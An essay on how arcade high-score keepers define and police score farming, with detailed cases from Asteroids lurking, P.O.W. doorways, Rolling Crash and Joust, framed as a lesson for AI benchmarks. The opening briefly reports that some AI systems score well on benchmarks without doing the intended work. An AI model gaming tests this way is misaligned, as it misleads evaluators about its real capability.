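# How arcade record-keepers police score farming, and what it implies for AI benchmarks

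## How arcade scores became records, and how players farmed them

Score farming means collecting points in a video game by a repeatable method that does not show the skill a record-keeper wants to measure. Players also call it leeching, milking or point-pressing. Arcade record-keepers, the organizations that set rules for high scores, check claims and publish rankings, have had to deal with it since the 1980s. People who rank AI systems by their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, now have much the same problem, because some systems score well without doing the work the testers intended.

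### Points, lives and counters

A coin buys one game on an arcade machine. The player starts with a few lives, earns points for hitting targets or collecting objects, and plays until the last life is gone. Space Invaders, released by the Japanese company Taito in 1978, showed a high score at the top of the screen. The Strong National Museum of Play credits the game with making that display standard, in its *arcade game* entry for a later Space Invaders machine.

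Most games of the period had no ending. Memory was scarce, so designers repeated one task, making it faster or more crowded each time until the player failed. According to Atari Archive's *Space Invaders*, some of Taito's own staff grumbled that they could not reach an end stage in the game. Since players could not compete to finish a game, points were the obvious way to compare them.

Extra lives make scores harder to compare. In Atari's Asteroids (1979), the player starts with three or four ships, which serve as lives, and earns another for every 10,000 points. The arcade owner sets the starting number with DIP switches, small hardware switches inside the cabinet. On the sequel, Asteroids Deluxe, the switches also set whether a bonus ship is earned at 10,000, 12,000 or 15,000 points, or not at all. Scores from machines with different settings are not quite scores at the same game, so record-keepers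 give each combination of game version, settings and rules its own leaderboard, or track.

Asteroids cannot display a score above 99,990. McFadden's *Asteroids Disassembly* (2021), an annotated listing of the game's program, shows that the program stores the score in two bytes of two decimal digits each and prints a zero after them. When a player passes 99,990, the display starts again from zero, which players call rollover, or turning the machine over. Scores of 50,000 and 250,000 therefore look the same on screen, and someone has to have counted the rollovers to tell them apart.

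Other games stop counting at a maximum score, which players call the counterstop. In Area 88, a Japanese shooting game, it is 9,999,990. Once several players reach the counterstop, the ranking can no longer separate them. Shmups Wiki's *STG Hall of Records*, a list of records for arcade shooting games, shows ten players tied at 9,999,999 in the 1980s game B-Wings.

### The record-keepers

In 1981 Walter Day, an American businessman, spent four months visiting more than a hundred arcades and writing down the high scores he found. That November he opened an arcade called Twin Galaxies in Ottumwa, Iowa, and in February 1982 he released his list as the Twin Galaxies National Scoreboard. Magazines reprinted it, and Guinness later took its video game records from Day. The early numbers were unreliable. *Dot Two* (2021), a history of Pac-Man records, traces the official best through press reports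 in the summer of 1982, from 3,400,000 in June to 3,147,430 in July and 5,971,440 in August. One arcade owner, whose customer Ricky Mori had reached 3 million before the machine gave out, doubted the August figure.

In Japan, the magazine Gamest published scores from 1986 to 1999, the magazine Arcadia took over until 2015, and the Japan Highscore Association has continued on its website since 2016. Shmups Wiki treats the three as one unbroken tradition, which is distinctive for closing rankings. A ranking closes when a player reaches a counterstop, the point where the score counter can go no higher. Rankings for some older games close at 10,000,000 points even if the counter could go higher, and the list then gives the score as "10,000,000+α". The Japanese keepers also close a ranking when somebody finds an infinite pattern, a farming method that a player can repeat without limit. They closed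 the ranking for Konami's A-Jax for that reason in May 1988, one month after Gamest printed the score that still heads it.

TASVideos, by contrast, is a site for runs made openly with software tools, so the usual complaint about unfair help does not arise. Players slow the game down, save their position and retry a moment until it comes out right. In November 2003 the site's founder, who goes by Bisqwit, saw a video of Super Mario Bros. 3 in which a player called Morimoto had used such tools to produce a faster run than a human could play unaided. He started the site within a couple of weeks.

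The MAME Action Replay Page, or MARP, uses similar technology for nearly the opposite purpose. MAME is a program that reproduces old arcade hardware on an ordinary computer. The MAME Development Team says it aims to preserve software history, with playable games as a way to validate the work. An early post in TASVideos' *Arcade Superplays* thread told tool-assisted players that MARP ranks players by score rather than time, bans slow motion, and holds players to Twin Galaxies rules. Players upload an INP file, a recording of every control input, which others can play back. Many record with WolfMAME, a version of MAME that, according to Retro Arcade Guides, blocks pausing, cheats and changes to the DIP switches.

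### Lurking in Asteroids

Asteroids is the best documented early case of farming, partly because its programmer, Ed Logg, has talked about it freely. Logg wanted players to keep shooting rocks, but a player could rest by leaving one small rock drifting. He therefore added flying saucers that appear when the screen is nearly clear. The large saucer fires at random, while the small one aims at the player. The small saucer was meant to make the player move: "you're going to die if you stick around!" Logg told Arcade Blogger in *Atari Asteroids*.

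The small saucer originally fired at the player as soon as it appeared. Field testers called that unfair, so Logg softened it. Arcade Blogger says he made the first shot miss, but *Atari Asteroids hardware*, by Oliver, Wiebelt and van der Bas, part of MAME's source code, reproduces an Atari technical tip that describes the saucer travelling one-sixth of the way across the screen before firing. Both versions gave the player a moment of safety, though the tip is probably the better guide to the chips Atari shipped.

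The second weakness was in the geometry. The Asteroids screen wraps around, so a ship or bullet that leaves on the left comes back on the right, but only the player's bullets can exploit this. The player waits close to the left edge. If the saucer enters from the left, it is almost on top of the ship and does not fire, and the player shoots it. If it enters from the right, it is a full screen away by the direct route but only a short distance away across the left edge. The player turns around, fires off the left side of the screen, and hits the saucer from behind, while the saucer can only fire back across the full screen.

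In *Asteroids*, players learned to shoot all but one or two small rocks, wait near the edge of the screen and kill saucers as they appeared. Atari's engineers called this lurking, and the name soon caught on. *Invasion of the Asteroids*, a magazine feature from the height of the craze reprinted by The Stacks Reader, lists the ways a lurking game could end: the player accidentally hits the last rock and starts a new wave, crashes into a saucer, or falls asleep.

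The scoring made this very attractive. A large rock is worth 20 points and breaks into two medium ones worth 50 each, which break into four small ones worth 100 each, so destroying all of it earns 520. The biggest wave has eleven large rocks. Clearing it earns 5,720 points and is about as dangerous as Asteroids gets, yet six small saucers are worth more. Logg had set the saucer's value for a target that shoots back, and the value stayed the same after players learned to destroy it before it fired. Even the game's safeguards helped lurkers. McFadden notes, in comments on the program's variables, that saucers appear more often when few rocks remain, which put pressure on idle players but gave lurkers more targets. The small saucer also becomes more accurate after 35,000 points (the random error in its aim roughly halves), but this makes no difference if the player destroys it before it fires.

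Atari did not expect this. After half a year of play, the best score anyone in its engineering building had reached was around 90,000. Eugene Lipkin, then president of the coin-operated division, told the magazine that players needed about three months to find what he called a safe place on the screen, and that reports then came in from all over. The engineers refused to believe the scores until a colleague from marketing drove them to an arcade to watch.

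Arcade owners complained because long games reduced their income. A machine in a good spot could take $1,000 a week, or 4,000 quarters. The magazine contrasts ninety-minute games with twenty-two-hour lurking games, during which the owner could have sold about fifteen of the shorter ones.

Atari's remedy was a set of replacement ROM chips, which store an arcade game's program. Each release of the program is called a ROM version. In the new version, the small saucer fires at once, towards the player, and its shots can cross the edge of the screen. The program listing shows that if the saucer is far to the ship's right, it shoots further right, so that the shot wraps around and arrives from the left. Owners of the first version had to swap four chips, and owners of the second only two. Atari's notice to owners attributed the excessive game times, perhaps rightly, to players' increased skill.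 The magazine's writer, a self-confessed addict, called lurking a weakling's strategy and compared it to fishing with dynamite, though he admitted in the same article that it took an alert player with a steady eye.

The 1981 sequel, Asteroids Deluxe, let saucers shoot across the edge of the screen from the start. Players found it too hard, so Atari made an easier version. According to Atari Compendium's *Asteroids Deluxe*, that version let players hunt the game's new enemy, the killer satellite, much as they had hunted saucers. Collectors believe there was also a third version, which may have prevented this.

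### The break-even point

A little arithmetic shows why lurking changed what the score meant. Suppose a kill is worth *v* points, an extra life comes every *B* points, and the player loses a life with probability *p* per kill. Each kill brings in v/B of a life and costs p of a life on average, so the expected change in lives per kill is

v/B − p

For a 1,000-point saucer and a ship every 10,000 points, v/B is 0.1. A player who loses fewer than one ship per ten saucers gains ships on average. (In the revision 4 program the small saucer in fact pays 990, as McFadden found, which moves the break-even point to 0.099.)

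A player who loses a ship every eight saucers falls short of breaking even: p is 0.125, so each kill brings an average net loss of 0.025 of a ship. Three ships last about 120 kills, which is 120,000 points. A player who loses a ship every twenty saucers gains an average of 0.05 of a ship per kill. After some 1,900 kills, this player has nearly a hundred ships in reserve, and on average the reserve keeps growing. Bad luck can still end the game early, while the reserve is small. But a modest difference in skill can produce an unlimited difference in possible scores. Past the break-even point, a score depends mostly on how many hours the player keeps going.

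Atari's chips were meant to change p, not v or B. Logg seems to have wished for a different fix. Atari Compendium's *Asteroids* quotes him as saying of the number of spare ships, "I wish I had set a limit." The program stored that number in a counter that could not go above 255.

The Asteroids record fits the formula. Guinness World Records' *Highest score on Asteroids (Atari, 1979)* lists John McAllister's score of 41,838,740, set on 5 April 2010 in 58 hours. That is about 720,000 points an hour, or a new ship every fifty seconds. McAllister built up 99 spare ships and left the machine running during breaks while the rocks and saucers destroyed them. At his average pace, he could replace all 99 in less than an hour and a half. Players could also keep Joust, another game of the period, going for days; one played for sixty-seven and a half hours in 1985.

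Hardware failures also limited scores. Before McAllister, the highest score in twenty-five years was Bill Carlton's 12,756,970 in 2004, and Halverson (2010), in *God of War Games*, says a hardware failure stopped him there.

Killingsworth, in *Start Press*, followed McAllister's attempt on a live video feed and thought a person could master the steering without enormous effort. He thought the hard part was concentrating through the monotony. He still admired the attempt, and compared it to a friend's swim across the English Channel. Endurance is a real ability, but a three-minute game at lunchtime doesn't test it. Killingsworth's early report gives the score as 41,338,740, exactly 500,000 lower than Guinness does, probably because of a mistyped digit. An Asteroids machine displays only the last five digits, which are the same in both scores, so its display could not have shown which was correct.

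Once people aim at a measure, it stops being a good measure. This principle is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Points in Asteroids are an easily read proxy for the ability to fly and shoot under pressure, which is hard to observe. The proxy worked as long as people played roughly the way Logg expected. An engineer who reached 90,000 after six months of practice was very likely better at Asteroids than one who reached 20,000. Then players began to look for points instead of trying to play well, and they found the easiest ones at the edge of the screen.

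### Farming, glitches and fraud

Lurkers scored real points by shooting saucers on unaltered machines. This makes farming awkward for record-keepers, because even a perfect recording would only confirm that the player did what they said. Somebody has to decide whether the method should count, and then write a rule about it or change the game.

A glitch is a fault that makes a program do something its programmers didn't intend. In Asteroids Deluxe, for example, the bonus counter resets to zero at 990,000 points, and the player then earns an extra ship for everything they hit, up to a maximum of nine. Lurking, by contrast, depended on a delay that Logg had put in on purpose. Glitches usually belong to a particular ROM version, so the record-keeper must first find out which version the player used and whether it has the fault, which can take some work. Players have long said that the earliest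 Asteroids let a ship hide, invulnerable, in the upper corners of the screen, but one book of the time put the spot in the lower left, and Logg told Atari Compendium that he knew of no such problem. A record can stand even when the player used a real glitch. The Shmups Wiki list includes a score of 9,999,990 on Area 88 with the remark "glitch exploited", and people who chase Missile Command records prefer revision 2, bugs included, to the more correct revision 3. Players can also farm a glitch if it rewards them more than once, and record-keepers then have to consider both the glitch and the farming.

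Fraud is a claim to a score that the player did not achieve under the stated conditions. Rules about strategy do little to stop it, so record-keepers have to check the evidence for the score. Todd Rogers long held a listed time of 32.04 seconds on Barnstorming, a flying game for Atari's home console. *I have reason to believe Todd Rogers was dishonest* (2017) argued that this time is provably impossible in the game. Twin Galaxies investigated and threw out Rogers's records.

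## Deciding whether a strategy is farming or skilled play

After ruling out fraud, record-keepers still have to decide whether a strategy is farming, and communities use a few different tests. Twin Galaxies considers whether the player was trying to progress through the game, MARP considers whether the player was in any danger, and TASVideos considers whether the trick could go on forever. Players of shooting games, who call farming "milking", mostly argue in its defense. These tests give the same result in the worst cases but different results in many others.

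### The progress test

Twin Galaxies has the widest rule, which Steven Lynn quotes in full in *What is NES High Score?* (Old School Gamer Magazine, January 2024). Lynn holds scoring records on the NES, Nintendo's home console of the 1980s.

Under the definition he quotes, a player is leeching when they score additional points by doing something that does not help them reach the next stage, screen or level, and nothing is preventing them from going on to it. More generally, players should always be making a "meaningful or conservative attempt" to progress, within the generally accepted "intended spirit and direction" of the game. These rules apply to every kind of game, from arcade machines to phones, unless a particular leaderboard has different rules.

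The condition about being free to advance matters because many games hold the player in place. In SNK's fighting game P.O.W.: Prisoners of War, the player cannot move on until every enemy on the screen is beaten, so points from those fights do not count as farming. The word "conservative" is presumably there to protect cautious players, who may wait a while for a safe opening but intend to take it. A player lurking in Asteroids has no such defense, because shooting the last rock would start the next wave.

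Bosses are harder to classify. A boss is a large enemy that blocks the way to the next stage, and some players leave one alive to keep scoring from it. Most people would call this leeching, and the duty to attempt progress supports that view. The condition about freedom to advance doesn't settle the question by itself, since the boss is in the way, but only because the player chooses not to kill it.

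In the part of the rule about the spirit of the game, "intended" seems to refer to the designers and "generally accepted" to the players, who may not want the same thing. Most arcade designers left no instructions on the matter, and when designers do give an opinion, it can conflict with the rest of the rule. *Is there any point in staying in the level longer*, a support page from the game studio The Behemoth, tells players that when a symbol appears, they can leave the level or stay for more points while the game gets harder. Staying fits the first part of the Twin Galaxies definition exactly, because the player gains points without progressing and is free to leave. It is also what the studio wanted people to do, so a referee would have to rely on the spirit of the game to excuse something that the more precise part of the rule forbids.

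Some designers try to prevent farming. An article in Game Developer about the studio BrainGoodGames treats it as a commandment that a game should always move towards its conclusion, so that no repeatable action takes the player further from the end. The simplest way to ensure this is a turn limit. Referees would rarely need the progress test for such a game, but most arcade designers of the 1980s didn't build games this way.

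### Doorways in P.O.W.

Lynn works through P.O.W. because he holds a record on it. Most of the game has a fixed number of enemies, so players have roughly the same points available. The exceptions are two of the boss fights and the doorways. Going through a doorway gives the player more enemies to fight and some power-ups to collect. The power-ups are worth no points and do not stack, but the enemies return and are worth points again every time the player re-enters.

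The first doorway has two enemies behind it, and a player could beat the same two over and over until the score counter reached its maximum or the player got bored or tired. Lynn finds this lame. His better objections are that the player misses most of the game and that the record becomes a test of endurance, or becomes meaningless once several people have reached the maximum score.

So P.O.W. is an easy case for the progress test, but Lynn calls the leeching rule the "most ambiguous and subjective rule in the scoring world" and says it doesn't always apply correctly to NES games. Two honest referees could watch the same player go through a doorway twice and disagree about whether the second visit was a meaningful attempt at progress.

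In practice, players get around this by limiting the number of visits. According to Lynn's article in Old School Gamer Magazine, most NES games of this kind have a specific rule on how often a player may re-enter such an area. Where there isn't one, most players accept up to two visits beyond the first, though not everyone in the community agrees. With three visits allowed, the first doorway in P.O.W. can supply at most six enemies. The doorways together then offer a finite number of points, the same for everybody, and a referee can check a recording by counting, without having to judge the spirit of the game.

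The three-visit limit is a good answer to the complaint, as far as it goes. The number is arbitrary, and four would have worked as well, but an arbitrary limit can still be fair if it applies to everyone. However, points from the permitted visits still count, so a player going for the record more or less has to farm all three times.

It also helps only where people have agreed on a number. Lynn says that the sites he uses decide on scores by community vote, including LVLUPscore, a rival to Twin Galaxies that launched in February 2021 with almost the same default rules. Voters who think a player leeches "too much" may vote no or not vote at all. For an obscure game with a handful of players, the decision remains about as subjective as before.

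Games with time limits are another exception. In Castlevania, an action game with a clock, a player can easily make enemies reappear, and in some sections the candles that hold items reappear too. A referee who applied the definition literally would call collecting these points leeching, because the player could be moving on. Lynn says the restrictions are totally lifted here because the clock limits how long a player can do it. He calls this point pressing, a term some players use for all farming but he uses only for the permitted kind. The definition he quotes includes nothing about a clock. The exception comes from the players' own practice, and it depends on whether the farming can continue indefinitely, not on whether the player is making progress.

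### The risk test and Rolling Crash

MARP, the site where players upload recordings from the arcade emulator MAME, has a shorter rule. A player may not keep gaining points without some degree of risk, and must keep moving to complete the level. MARP members call this rule 2h, but in *Acceptable Settings for 1942/MARP Rule 2h*, The TJT quotes an older rule 2h about machine settings. Anyone citing the rule by number should therefore check the date.

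"Some degree of risk" is an easy standard to meet. A player lurking in Asteroids who loses a ship every twenty saucers is at risk, yet still gains ships on average. Danger limits the score only if *p*, the chance of losing a life on each kill, is greater than v/B, the points per kill divided by the points needed for an extra life.

In a game with no extra lives, v/B is zero, and any steady risk will eventually end the game. A player can then expect about v/p points from each life. At 100 points and a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying per kill, that is 100,000 points, which may be a lot but is not unlimited. The demand for risk therefore works reasonably well in games without extra lives and badly in games that award them. There, the rule has to rely on its other half, which is a shorter version of the progress test.

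MARP applied the rule to Rolling Crash, a little-played arcade game. On 3 September, Cicca (2020) complained in *Rolling Crash leeching spot* that the top score on the site's list had come from leeching. A bonus target kept appearing in the middle of the screen, and the player kept collecting it instead of finishing the level. The player had 18,252 points before this and about 100,000 afterwards, so farming supplied more than four-fifths of the total.

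Cicca wanted MARP to write a special rule for the game and either zero the score or cut it to 18,252. Cicca had also played levels 10 and 12 in more recent versions of MAME, where the target didn't seem to come back repeatedly, and wondered whether improvements in version 0.150 had fixed a fault. If so, MARP could require that version or a later one. Cicca asked for feedback, and asked again three months later, but nobody answered.

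A member called giro-X eventually looked into it. MAME's change log listed an adjustment to the game's processor speed and some other improvements, but giro-X doubted that the speed change explained the difference. giro-X also preferred banning the technique to accepting scores only from certain versions. When giro-X played the recording back at more than twenty-two times normal speed, the farming still lasted a few minutes. If it lasted three, that would be over an hour of real play. The player seemed to giro-X to have stopped on purpose, at the counterstop.

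giro-X drafted a ban on deliberately leaving the level unfinished to collect the bonus item forever, but did not know whether to zero the score or reduce it. The reply was brief. MARP already had a general rule against this, rule 2h, so please zero the score. giro-X did so, adding with some pride that it was a first disqualification, and wondered why nobody had done it before.

The decision looks right, and the general rule made it much easier than Cicca and giro-X had expected. They had been trying to find out whether the repeating target was a fault of the emulator or a feature of the original machine. Under rule 2h the answer doesn't matter, because in either case the player was safe and was not trying to finish the level. A rule specific to this game would have had to wait until somebody noticed the problem, which could have taken a very long time because hardly anyone was playing it.

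Rule 2h contains no exception for finite leeching, but giro-X remarked that he or she would have taken a different approach if the number of lives left had limited the leeching. Like the Castlevania players, giro-X was considering whether the farming would run out.

### The limit test

TASVideos mainly considers whether a player can keep adding points indefinitely by repeating the same actions. Danger means little in its tool-assisted runs. The site aims to publish the best known run for each goal. If the goal is points and another hour of repetition always adds more, anyone willing to spend that hour can beat the published run.

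If a player can bring the game back to an earlier situation with more points than before, they can repeat the loop and keep raising their score until the counter runs out of digits. A game that has no such loop and eventually ends has a highest possible score, even if nobody knows what it is.

Finding that score can be difficult, which caused a problem for an earlier version of the TASVideos rule. The discussion *TAS and scoring* quotes the old wording, which required the maximum to be easy to define and absolute, with nothing higher possible even in theory. A contributor, FatRatKnight, thought this far too strict. He had made a run of one level of Krazy Kreatures, in which the player clears lines for a limited time. He knew that the score had a ceiling and believed his strategy was very good, but he could not prove that no better strategy existed. He argued that he should not have to, since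 speedrunners do not have to prove that nobody could ever go faster. The moderator Noxxa replied that a run's goal has to be exact even if its execution need not be perfect. Noxxa also refused to consider any proposal that would oblige the site to publish a 74-hour pinball run.

The later draft, TASVideos' *Maximum points*, drops the demand for proof. Neither filling the counter nor overflowing it back to zero or below counts as a maximum score. Something in the game itself has to stop players from scoring indefinitely. Players should not use a technique they can repeat without limit to delay the ending and score until the counter fills up or overflows. The draft's examples are warping backwards, farming extra lives to spend them, and a glitch that stops the clock in the boxing game Punch-Out. If a player cannot finish a game without such a technique, the game is not eligible.

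This rule is more exact than the progress test or the risk test, but the people who worked on it found two weak points. In a debate with Memory and others, the site administrator feos imagined a game in which going left scores points forever, going right scores 100 points once, and either choice wins. Calling the 100-point run a maximum score "feels really dumb", feos wrote, and the difference between the allowed action and the banned one could be tiny. Super Mario Bros. has a real version of the problem, because Mario can repeat a stage by dying and collecting extra lives. Banning either the deaths or the extra lives would limit the repeats, but the rule doesn't determine which to ban.

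The other weakness is that somebody may discover a loop after the site has published the run. Another administrator might then have to withdraw a record that broke no known rule. This didn't trouble Alyosha, who writes emulator code for the site. He argued that if a game turns out to have no maximum score, it never had one, and the site should drop the category. feos felt that if the site had to unpublish a run, something was wrong with its rules. I think Alyosha's position is more consistent, though it is harder to accept for a player whose own run is withdrawn.

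TASVideos made maximum score a standard category in its own right on 14 July 2022, according to its rule history. The site has replaced the draft with a single line forbidding infinite scoring loops that delay completion, and is fairly lenient about everything else. During the 2021 overhaul of the site's categories, fsvgm777, a senior publisher there, wrote that milking should be fair game if the player can't do it indefinitely, which would allow even a dull hour of farming.

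### When milking takes skill

Shooting-game players are more inclined to defend farming as play. In January 2024, Licorice asked in *Penalizing milking on score boards?* why nobody corrects scores for farming. Licorice assumed that leaderboards were meant to measure skill at the challenging and interesting parts of a game, "not patience with developer oversights". Most replies were unsympathetic.

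A player called Kazact held that any milking with a timeout or some risk is legitimate. Kazact might not want to do it personally, but thought the people who did had got more out of the game, and saw no reason to adjust anybody's score. This is much more permissive than MARP's rule, which requires both risk and movement towards the end of the level.

The best example on Kazact's side is checkpoint milking in the shooting game R-Type. When the ship is destroyed, the game sends the player back to a fixed point, and the enemies after it reappear. A player with lives to spare can score from a high-scoring stretch, die on purpose, and score from it again. In many games with checkpoints like this, the ship comes back without its upgrades, so the same stretch is much harder.

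Another player, Jeneki, dislikes this kind of milking but respects the people who can do it. They have to get through the rest of the game without losing a life and recover at the checkpoint worth the most points, all in the same run. DejahThoris added that doing the hard part five times with no upgrades is much harder than doing it once with them. Licorice agreed that milking one part of the game Image Fight takes real skill and strategy, but considered it an exception.

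Checkpoint milking can go on forever if it earns extra lives at least as fast as it uses them. If each deliberate death lets the player collect *g* points, and the game gives an extra life every *B* points, then each cycle uses one life and earns *g*/*B* of another. With made-up figures of 60,000 for *g* and 100,000 for *B*, each cycle uses a net 0.4 of a life, so ten spare lives last for 25 cycles and earn 1,500,000 points. If *g* is at least *B*, the lives never run out, which players call an infinite recovery pattern. Steven, another participant, suggested altering such games so that a recovery earns fewer points than an extra life requires, which would keep *g* below *B*.

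The same arithmetic applies to the Castlevania exception. A timer limits how many points a player can collect in one life. If those points are enough to earn an extra life, and the player can start the section again, the timer doesn't limit the total score. Lynn does not suggest that Castlevania works this way, but a record-keeper who lifts the rules because a game has a timer should check what happens when it runs out.

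Licorice's own example, Thunder Dragon 2, went less well. The third-stage boss normally leaves after a while, but if the first phase of the fight times out, a bug stops the second phase from ever timing out. One player used this to milk the boss for twenty minutes and finished with 6,204,320 points. Another skipped the milking and finished with 6,136,880, about one percent less. Licorice asked which run reflected better play, expecting people to prefer the second.

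Lethe pointed out that the two players had used different ships. The best known score was 6,447,380 with one ship and 6,247,270 with the other, which the milker used, so the milked run might be the more impressive. The comparison therefore doesn't show what Licorice wanted it to, because the gap of 67,440 points combines the effects of the milking and the ship. Lethe also doubted that the milking could continue indefinitely, because Japanese record-keepers would then have closed the game's ranking, and they hadn't. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't explain what would eventually stop the milking.

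Licorice did identify a serious difficulty with banning checkpoint milking, which is that a deliberate death can look just like an accidental one. If referees treat every death at a well-known milking spot as farming, they will throw out good runs by players who were just unlucky there. They could try to judge intent instead, but then they would have to decide what counts as a "meaningful attempt", as under the Twin Galaxies rule, and a good player can presumably fake an accident convincingly.

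### Five strategies under four tests

The table applies the tests to strategies from these discussions. "Farming" means that the test would exclude the points. The communities have not ruled on most of the combinations, so the verdicts follow from the wording of each rule, except for the decisions already described.

| Strategy | Progress test (Twin Galaxies) | Risk test (MARP) | Limit test (TASVideos draft) | Timeout or risk (Kazact) |
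|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Crash: collecting the same bonus target | Farming | Farming | Farming | Farming |
| P.O.W.: re-entering a doorway without limit | Farming | Farming: some danger, but no movement towards the end | Farming | Unclear: depends how dangerous two enemies are |
| Castlevania: making enemies reappear before time runs out | Farming as worded, allowed in practice | Unclear: some danger, but the player lingers | Allowed, if the clock really ends it | Allowed |
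| R-Type: dying on purpose at a checkpoint | Farming | Unclear: high risk, but the player keeps going back | Allowed if the lives run out, otherwise farming | Allowed |
| Thunder Dragon 2: keeping the stage 3 boss alive | Farming, if the player counts as free to advance | Farming: no movement towards the end | Disputed: depends whether it can go on forever | Unclear: no timeout, so depends on the danger |

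Rolling Crash is the only case that gets the same answer everywhere. It also needed a ruling least, though nobody had made one.

The sharpest disagreement is over R-Type. A Twin Galaxies referee would see a player giving up progress for points, and a TASVideos judge would see a finite supply of lives turning into a finite number of points. Both are correct. They differ because Twin Galaxies needs scores that reflect natural play, while TASVideos needs scores that have a maximum. Kazact instead wants credit for whatever was hard to do. A strategy can easily meet one of these criteria and not the others.

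The tests also require different kinds of evidence. To apply the progress test, a referee must judge what the player was trying to do. The limit test depends on a fact about the program that perhaps nobody knows yet, as with the boss in Thunder Dragon 2. The risk test falls between the two, because a referee can see roughly how dangerous a situation is, but a great player makes dangerous situations look safe. This may be why communities that start with a general principle so often end up writing a specific rule, such as a number of doorways.

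### Whether there is anything to exploit

Some players think the distinction between farming and skilled play is confused. They argue that the player only collects the points the machine awards, so there is nothing behind the points to exploit. In the discussion that Licorice started, a player called Lemnear asked whether milking wasn't just a scoring technique. Another, pja, wasn't surprised that people who compete for score use the number the game shows.

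The objection is stronger for arcade games than for most things that people measure. A school exam score is a proxy for knowledge, which students have or lack whether or not anyone tests them. It is harder to say what an Asteroids score is a proxy for. It may be skill, but if that means skill at scoring points in Asteroids, the lurkers had plenty of it.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known account of playing a game, which he described as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could easily get the ball into the hole by carrying it, but accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no golf. Suits called this acceptance the lusory attitude, from the Latin for play. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) applies the idea to an AI agent named Eko, which hopped around a ring of blocks, following a rule it had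 set itself not to touch the ground.

Suits's scheme seems at first to favor the objector. It distinguishes players from cheats, who pursue the goal but ignore the rules; triflers, who keep the rules but don't pursue the goal; and spoilsports, who do neither. A farmer obeys every rule in the program and pursues points harder than anyone else, so on this account the farmer is playing the game properly.

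The leaderboard can have stricter rules than the program enforces. Everyone already accepts that some efficient ways of getting a high score are off limits, such as using an emulator to write one into the game's memory. When Twin Galaxies bans leeching, it forbids another shortcut, just as golf forbids carrying the ball to the hole. Players accept the ban because they want the contest it makes possible. In Suits's sense, P.O.W. with a limit of three visits to a doorway is a different game from P.O.W. with unlimited visits, even though both run on the same program.

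This answers the claim that nothing can be exploited, but it doesn't help a record-keeper when a new strategy appears that no rule covers. Fred D'Agostino argued in *The Ethos of Games* (1981) that written rules alone never determine how people play. He said every game also has an ethos, meaning the conventions for applying its rules in actual situations. His main example was basketball. The rules make it a non-contact sport, yet players bump into each other constantly. Officials allow much of it because everyone prefers the game that way, so some conduct is against the rules but acceptable.

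Farming is the reverse, conduct that the program permits but the players do not accept. Twin Galaxies appeals to an ethos, in D'Agostino's sense, when it refers to a generally accepted spirit, and Lynn does the same in describing a good rule set as one that the community considers natural and legitimate. Read this way, the phrase has some content, because an experienced P.O.W. player knows that a third visit will usually be accepted and that a thirtieth won't.

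A referee can appeal to an ethos only if one exists, though, and Rolling Crash had too few players to have much of one. Shooting-game players disagree about milking. One said that a game with milking probably isn't worth playing for score, and another replied that this would rule out the entire Darius series and several other favorites. "Generally accepted" has no clear meaning when players are split like this, so a referee who applies it is choosing a side.

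C. Thi Nguyen's *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) suggests how to choose. It distinguishes people who play because they value winning from people who take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen calls the second kind striving play. Points make a striving player want something for an hour or two, and that desire produces an activity worth having. So a scoring system can be bad because the activity it produces is dull, even if everybody follows it perfectly.

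On this view, boredom is a legitimate argument against milking, although the players who use it often sound apologetic. Jeneki will milk bosses in Giga Wing and Mars Matrix, where milking is interesting and quick, but not in ESP Ra.De., where it takes longer and is no fun. This is a judgment about the struggle, and judging that way explains why the same community might reasonably allow milking in one game and ban it in another. Those rules would look inconsistent if the only question were what a point is worth.

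Nguyen's more recent book, *The Score* (2026), asks why scores can be enjoyable in games but deadening at work. Players adopt a game's goal for a while and then drop it. Corporate and government metrics encourage people to let an outside authority set their values, and to care about what is easy to count instead of what matters. Leaderboards share features with both. The people on them can change a rule that makes them miserable, which employees seldom can. But a leaderboard also compares strangers who may never meet, so its referees want rules that anyone can apply in the same way. A limit of three visits to a doorway is the kind of simple, countable substitute for judgment that Nguyen worries about, but here the players seem better off with it.

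Speedrunners, who race to finish a game as fast as possible and usually ignore points, show how much freedom a community has to set its own rules. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025) describes them as setting aside the designers' intended rules and redefining a game's goals for themselves. Their most popular category allows nearly all glitches, while high-score players of the same NES games almost always ban them, and neither group has misunderstood the games.

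Speedrunners also vote on their rules, and *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) reports a complaint from a scholar named Ricksand that voting makes the rules arbitrary. The paper answers that speedrunning is arbitrary by nature. That seems right, and it applies to high scores too. An arbitrary rule is unfair to players only if they learn of it after they have played, or if the referee applies it to some players and not others. Players who want to compete in a way the rules forbid can still do so because, as Kazact told Licorice, anyone can set up a score track with their own rules.

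## Choosing a remedy for a farming strategy

Once players agree that a strategy is farming, a record-keeper must decide how to respond. The mildest response is to allow it, perhaps with a note beside the score. A stricter keeper can ban the technique, cap how often players use it, remove the extra lives that make it worthwhile, or put it on a separate track. Sometimes the maker changes the game, and in Japan the keepers may stop ranking the game altogether. These remedies differ in how much work they take, how easily a referee can enforce them, and how they affect existing records.

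Joust, released by the American company Williams in 1982, allows an unusually direct comparison because several of these remedies have been applied to the same exploit.

### The pterodactyl trick

In Joust, the player rides a flying ostrich and knocks enemy riders off their buzzards by hitting them from above. A wave ends when no enemies are left. If the player takes too long, a pterodactyl appears. It is worth 1,000 points, as much as the most valuable rider. It is normally hard to kill because the player has to face it and line up the lance exactly with its mouth.

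Games Database's *joust* explains the trick. The player lures the last enemy of the wave down to the lava at the bottom of the screen, where a creature called the lava troll grabs it and holds it alive, so the wave can't end. The player then stands in the center of the middle platform, and the next pterodactyl flies straight into the lance. The collision knocks the player back a little, so they shuffle back to the center of the platform and wait for another. With practice, the player can kill a steady stream of pterodactyls, about two a second.

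Williams presumably meant the pterodactyl to hurry slow players along, like the saucers in Asteroids, and it backfired in the same way. The numbers are much bigger, though, with two kills a second earning 7.2 million points an hour. At the usual setting of an extra life every 20,000 points, that is a life every ten seconds. Each kill earns a twentieth of a life, so the player breaks even at one death in twenty kills. Dying also frees the trapped enemy, and the player has to set up the trick again, except on wave 47, the last one where the trick works, when the enemy stays trapped.

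### Changing the game

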